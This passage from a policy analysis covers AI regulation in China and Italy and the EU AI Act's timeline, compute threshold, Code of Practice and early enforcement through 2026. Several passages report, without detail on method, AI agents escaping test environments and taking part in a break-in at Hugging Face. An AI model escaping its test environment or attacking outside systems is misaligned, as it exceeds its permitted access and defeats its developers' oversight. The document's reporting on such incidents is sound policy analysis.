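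748 + 48 + 72 = 868 filed services by the end of April 2026

By the same method, there were 530 registered applications. Reviews have also become faster. Beijing, which had 216 of the filed models by February, had cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). A well-funded company can tolerate that delay, but it is long for a start-up whose rivals release new models every few weeks.

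Many products still break the rules. In July 2026 the CAC announced that the first phase of a campaign against misuse of AI had dealt with more than 14,000 products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information, Merits & Tree reported. The summary doesn't show how many of these products lacked a filing, but the number suggests that regulators look for breaches after launch.

### Censorship and safety in one test

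Critics mainly object that the Measures make AI companies carry out political censorship. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites people to overthrow the state or undermines national unity. In Backer's view, the Measures seek to align generative AI with these values. The 2024 standard listed 31 risks and put eight of them, including subversion and harm to the national image, under the heading of core socialist values. One result is that Chinese chatbots decline to discuss the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

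Defenders can rightly answer that the other 23 risks include discrimination, invasion of privacy and theft of business secrets, which democracies also regulate. They are also right that every government bans some content, and that companies operating in China had to censor their websites before they had chatbots. But the objection still stands, because a German company can challenge a content rule before independent judges and criticise it in public, while a Chinese developer has little prospect of doing either successfully. If officials may refuse a release because of what a model's answers might lead people to believe, their power is dangerous however well they test for privacy.

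Despite the criticism, other governments could copy part of China's approach. Chinese regulators have made hundreds of developers test their models against written standards before release, whereas in 2023 the White House only asked companies to do so. A government could keep the procedure and replace the political questions with tests of whether a model will help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It would need evaluators who could recognise a dangerous answer in those fields, which is much harder than spotting a forbidden slogan.

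### Power over release

Italy and China could act quickly because they regulated services that officials could inspect. Any official can open a public chatbot, look for a privacy notice and ask it questions, but can't see a training run from outside. Both governments also knew whom to hold responsible, because Italy's order named OpenAI and China's Measures cover whoever provides the service. Both could also cut off customers' access, which gave a company reason to respond within weeks even when it expected to win in court years later.

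The same choice of target meant that neither government limited the computing power used in training or required developers to give notice of large training runs. Both regulated training data, and a strict ruling on data could in principle force a developer to retrain its model from scratch, but OpenAI resumed service in Italy with the models it already had.

At four- to fivefold annual growth, the largest training run grows by about 12 to 14% in the 29 days that ChatGPT was blocked in Italy. Stanzione's order did not slow that growth. China's exemption leaves a wider gap, because it covers a developer's internal use of a model that it hasn't offered to the public. A Chinese company running an internal test like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in would not have had to file anything under the Measures.

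## The EU's AI Act and the years before it applied

Italy acted against ChatGPT under a law already in force. The EU was also writing a law specifically for AI, the AI Act, and the draft was almost two years old when Italy issued its order. The Act is therefore a good test of how long binding rules take when legislators already have a draft. The Commission, the EU's executive, could enforce the Act's rules for foundation models only from 2 August 2026, more than five years after proposing it.

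### A draft without foundation models

The Commission's April 2021 proposal classified AI systems by their intended use. A system for screening job applicants, for example, counted as high-risk, so its developer would have to test and document it. The proposal had no rules for models without a fixed use, which didn't fit this scheme. The term "foundation model" came into use only four months later.

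The European Parliament added rules for foundation models to its version of the AI Act on 14 June 2023. They required the developer of any foundation model to reduce foreseeable risks, have the model evaluated, document it and register it in an EU database. Developers of generative models would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on. Parliament set no compute threshold, so a start-up would have had much the same duties as OpenAI.

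In November, with the negotiations almost over, France, Germany and Italy objected. In a joint paper that Reuters obtained, they called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no penalties at first. They argued that the risks came from applications of AI, not from the underlying technology. France and Germany also had companies to protect, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, which hoped to compete with American developers.

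Although a model usually does harm through the way someone uses it, regulating only applications would have put much of the burden on smaller companies that build products on other developers' models. These companies can't see how the developer trained the model and often can't repair a dangerous ability. Rules for applications also wouldn't have helped prevent the theft of model weights.

Negotiators reached a compromise on 8 December that gave Parliament binding duties backed by fines and gave the three governments codes that developers could use to comply. The heaviest duties apply only to the largest models.

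| Date | Step | Years since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adds duties for foundation models | 2.1 |
| 8 December 2023 | Political agreement | 2.6 |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 3.3 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for new general-purpose models | 4.3 |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission can investigate and fine | 5.3 |
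| 2 August 2027 | Models released before August 2025 must comply | 6.3 |

Half of the time between the proposal and enforcement came after the political agreement. At four- to fivefold annual growth, the largest training run would have grown over those 2.65 years by a factor of:

4^2.65 ≈ 39 to 5^2.65 ≈ 71

Some of this delay was hard to avoid. Lawyers had to finish the text, Parliament and the member states had to vote on it, and the Commission had to set up an AI Office to supervise developers. But legislators could have avoided the last year of delay by having developers' duties and the Commission's powers to investigate start together. Instead, developers had duties for a year before the Commission could investigate them (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

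### How the rules for models work

The Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for what this period's researchers called a foundation model. The company that puts one on the EU market, its provider, has four basic duties:

- keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request
- give companies that build on the model the information they need
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
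- publish a summary of the training data

A provider that releases its model's weights under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two obligations, unless the model poses systemic risk. Under the Act, a systemic risk is one large enough to affect the EU market as a whole, through harm to public health, safety, security or fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, including those used for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data.

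The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, which can happen before training ends. The provider may then argue that the model has unusual characteristics and doesn't pose a systemic risk despite its size. The Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as its abilities, training data and number of users. The Scientific Panel of independent experts can start this process by issuing an alert, which a simple majority of the panel must approve, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

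Providers of models with systemic risk have to evaluate them, including by red-teaming, and assess and reduce the risks. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the model and the hardware it runs on. The Act doesn't require them to get official approval before training or releasing a model.

The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the member states object within a few months. The EU's threshold is therefore harder to change than the one in Biden's order, but easier to change than California's.

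### Why the EU chose 10^25

The American threshold was ten times higher than the EU's, although it triggered only reports, while the EU's brought heavier duties. The difference makes sense given which models each government wanted to reach. Biden's order was aimed at the next generation, whereas the Commission said in 2023 that its threshold covered the most advanced models of the day, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4 had taken about twice as much compute as the EU's threshold, and Gemini Ultra five times as much.

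A threshold of 10^26 would have covered no model then on sale. Parliament had initially demanded duties for every foundation model, so it would probably not have accepted an empty top tier. A threshold of 10^25 also excluded Mistral's and Aleph Alpha's 2023 models, which must have made it easier for France and Germany to accept. The right to contest the presumption gave legislators another reason to risk setting the threshold too low.

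The choice was soon outdated. By mid-2025, before the duties began, twelve companies instead of three had models above the threshold, including one French company.

### Codes and pledges for the wait

On 31 May 2023, Margrethe Vestager, then in charge of the Commission's digital policy, said that the Act would take effect in two and a half to three years at best, and that this was far too late. Her estimate was close, since the duties began after 2.2 years and enforcement after 3.2. She proposed that the EU and the United States draft a voluntary code of conduct within weeks and invite companies to sign it. No separate transatlantic code followed, but the work fed into the G7's code of October 2023.

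A week before Vestager's announcement, her colleague Thierry Breton had agreed with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to develop an AI Pact, under which companies would start applying the Act early. Companies did not sign its pledges until September 2024, 16 months later, when the Act was already in force. The more than 100 signatories included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Apple or Meta.

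The Pact's core pledges were also modest. Companies promised to adopt a strategy for complying with the Act, identify systems likely to count as high-risk, and teach their staff about AI. These steps would help prepare a bank that uses AI to assess loans, but they have little to do with testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities.

The third interim measure, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, was much more substantial. The Act called for the Code. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and nearly 1,000 participants contributed. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, more than two months late and about three weeks before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began.

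The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has chapters on transparency and copyright that apply to all providers. Its chapter on safety and security, for models with systemic risk, covers at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A signatory writes a framework with measurable limits on acceptable risk and tests each model against them before release. The signatory also has independent evaluators test the model, unless it can show that the model is similar to one already found safe or that no qualified evaluator is available.

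Each signatory decides how much risk is acceptable, as under the companies' own scaling policies, but it has to set the limit in advance and send the AI Office its framework and a report on each model. Outsiders see much less, because signatories only have to publish summaries, and only when a model may be riskier than others already available in the EU.

| Position on the Code | Companies |
|---|---|
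| Signed all chapters | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha and others |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Did not sign | Meta, Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek |

Meta refused to sign the Code, objecting that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Companies have the same duties whether or not they sign, but signatories can point to the Code to show that they are meeting them. Other providers have to show that their own methods are adequate and can expect more questions. The Commission can also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when setting a fine, which gives the Code a legal weight that the White House commitments never had.

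### Requests for information, and no fines so far

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models and order a provider to reduce risks, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to:

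0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million

Refusing to answer a request can also lead to a fine, as Stan (2026) noted in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A regulation in force since 10 August covers how providers must give officials access to a model and how the Commission must conduct a case that may end in a fine. The Future of Life Institute reproduces the regulation in *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

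The AI Office has few people for this work. Shortly before the powers began, 40 of its 140 staff worked on safety (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but the lawyer Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. His date is more likely, since 29 August was a Saturday. The office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring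 after release. It sent a second set of questions to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office.

The break-ins by AI agents that summer made the security questions urgent. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which relied on a Euronews report, OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests.

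On 6 November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, which models were involved, and what they had changed since. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that both companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She also said that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. If so, companies need a duty to monitor their agents closely enough to notice incidents, as well as a duty to report them.

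It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers say the exemption includes the tests from which the agents escaped. A Commission official replied that the Act would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*).

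That is a sensible aim, but the exemption depends on whether the company has put the model on the market, not on where the damage occurs. The Commission would struggle to defend its reading for the unreleased OpenAI model that took part in the attack on Hugging Face. It would have a better case for any model in these incidents that European customers could already use. Only a court can settle the question, and a fine would probably be the quickest way to bring it to court.

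By early December 2026, no fine or order against a model provider had been made public. Four months is a short time for a regulator to build a case; the Garante took a year and a half to fine OpenAI.

The EU's 2026 amendments did not change the timetable for general-purpose models. They postponed the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Although a statute is harder to withdraw than a promise, legislators can still postpone it shortly before it applies.

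The same amendments banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. On that day the Commission sent Google, Apple and Meta questions about "nudification" apps under an older law, the Digital Services Act, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). It had used the same law in January, before the ban applied, to investigate X over sexualised images made with its chatbot Grok.

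### Preparing for the law or filling the wait

The transatlantic code and the AI Pact were mostly stopgaps until the AI Act applied. The Code of Practice did more to prepare companies, although it came too late to help much before the duties began. It gave them a year to write frameworks, find outside evaluators and set up incident reporting before anyone could fine them. xAI replaced its draft framework with a full one in August 2025, within weeks of signing the safety chapter. Mätzler describes the AI Office's supervision in that year as very cooperative. Virkkunen told Diário de Notícias in *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* that all the leading companies had answered the first requests about security.

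Anthropic and OpenAI had scaling policies long before the Code, so the Code had little to do with their adopting them. A year after the Act began requiring training-data summaries for new models, more than 30 companies had still not published one. The summary is one of the Act's simplest requirements, so their failure to publish it suggests that an unenforced duty had little more effect on these companies than a voluntary commitment would have.

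The Code also did little to help officials check what companies told them. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that a group of organisations and researchers wrote to EU leaders in November, saying that the most demanding duties rested on providers' own declarations. The group wanted the EU to be able to verify figures such as compute use and test results.

The Code may go further in one respect than the law it was meant to prepare for, because its signatories promised to manage risks throughout a model's life, including during development. If a court decides that the Act exempts tests on unreleased models, OpenAI and Anthropic will still have promised to make those tests safe, but the Commission won't be able to fine them for breaking that promise alone.
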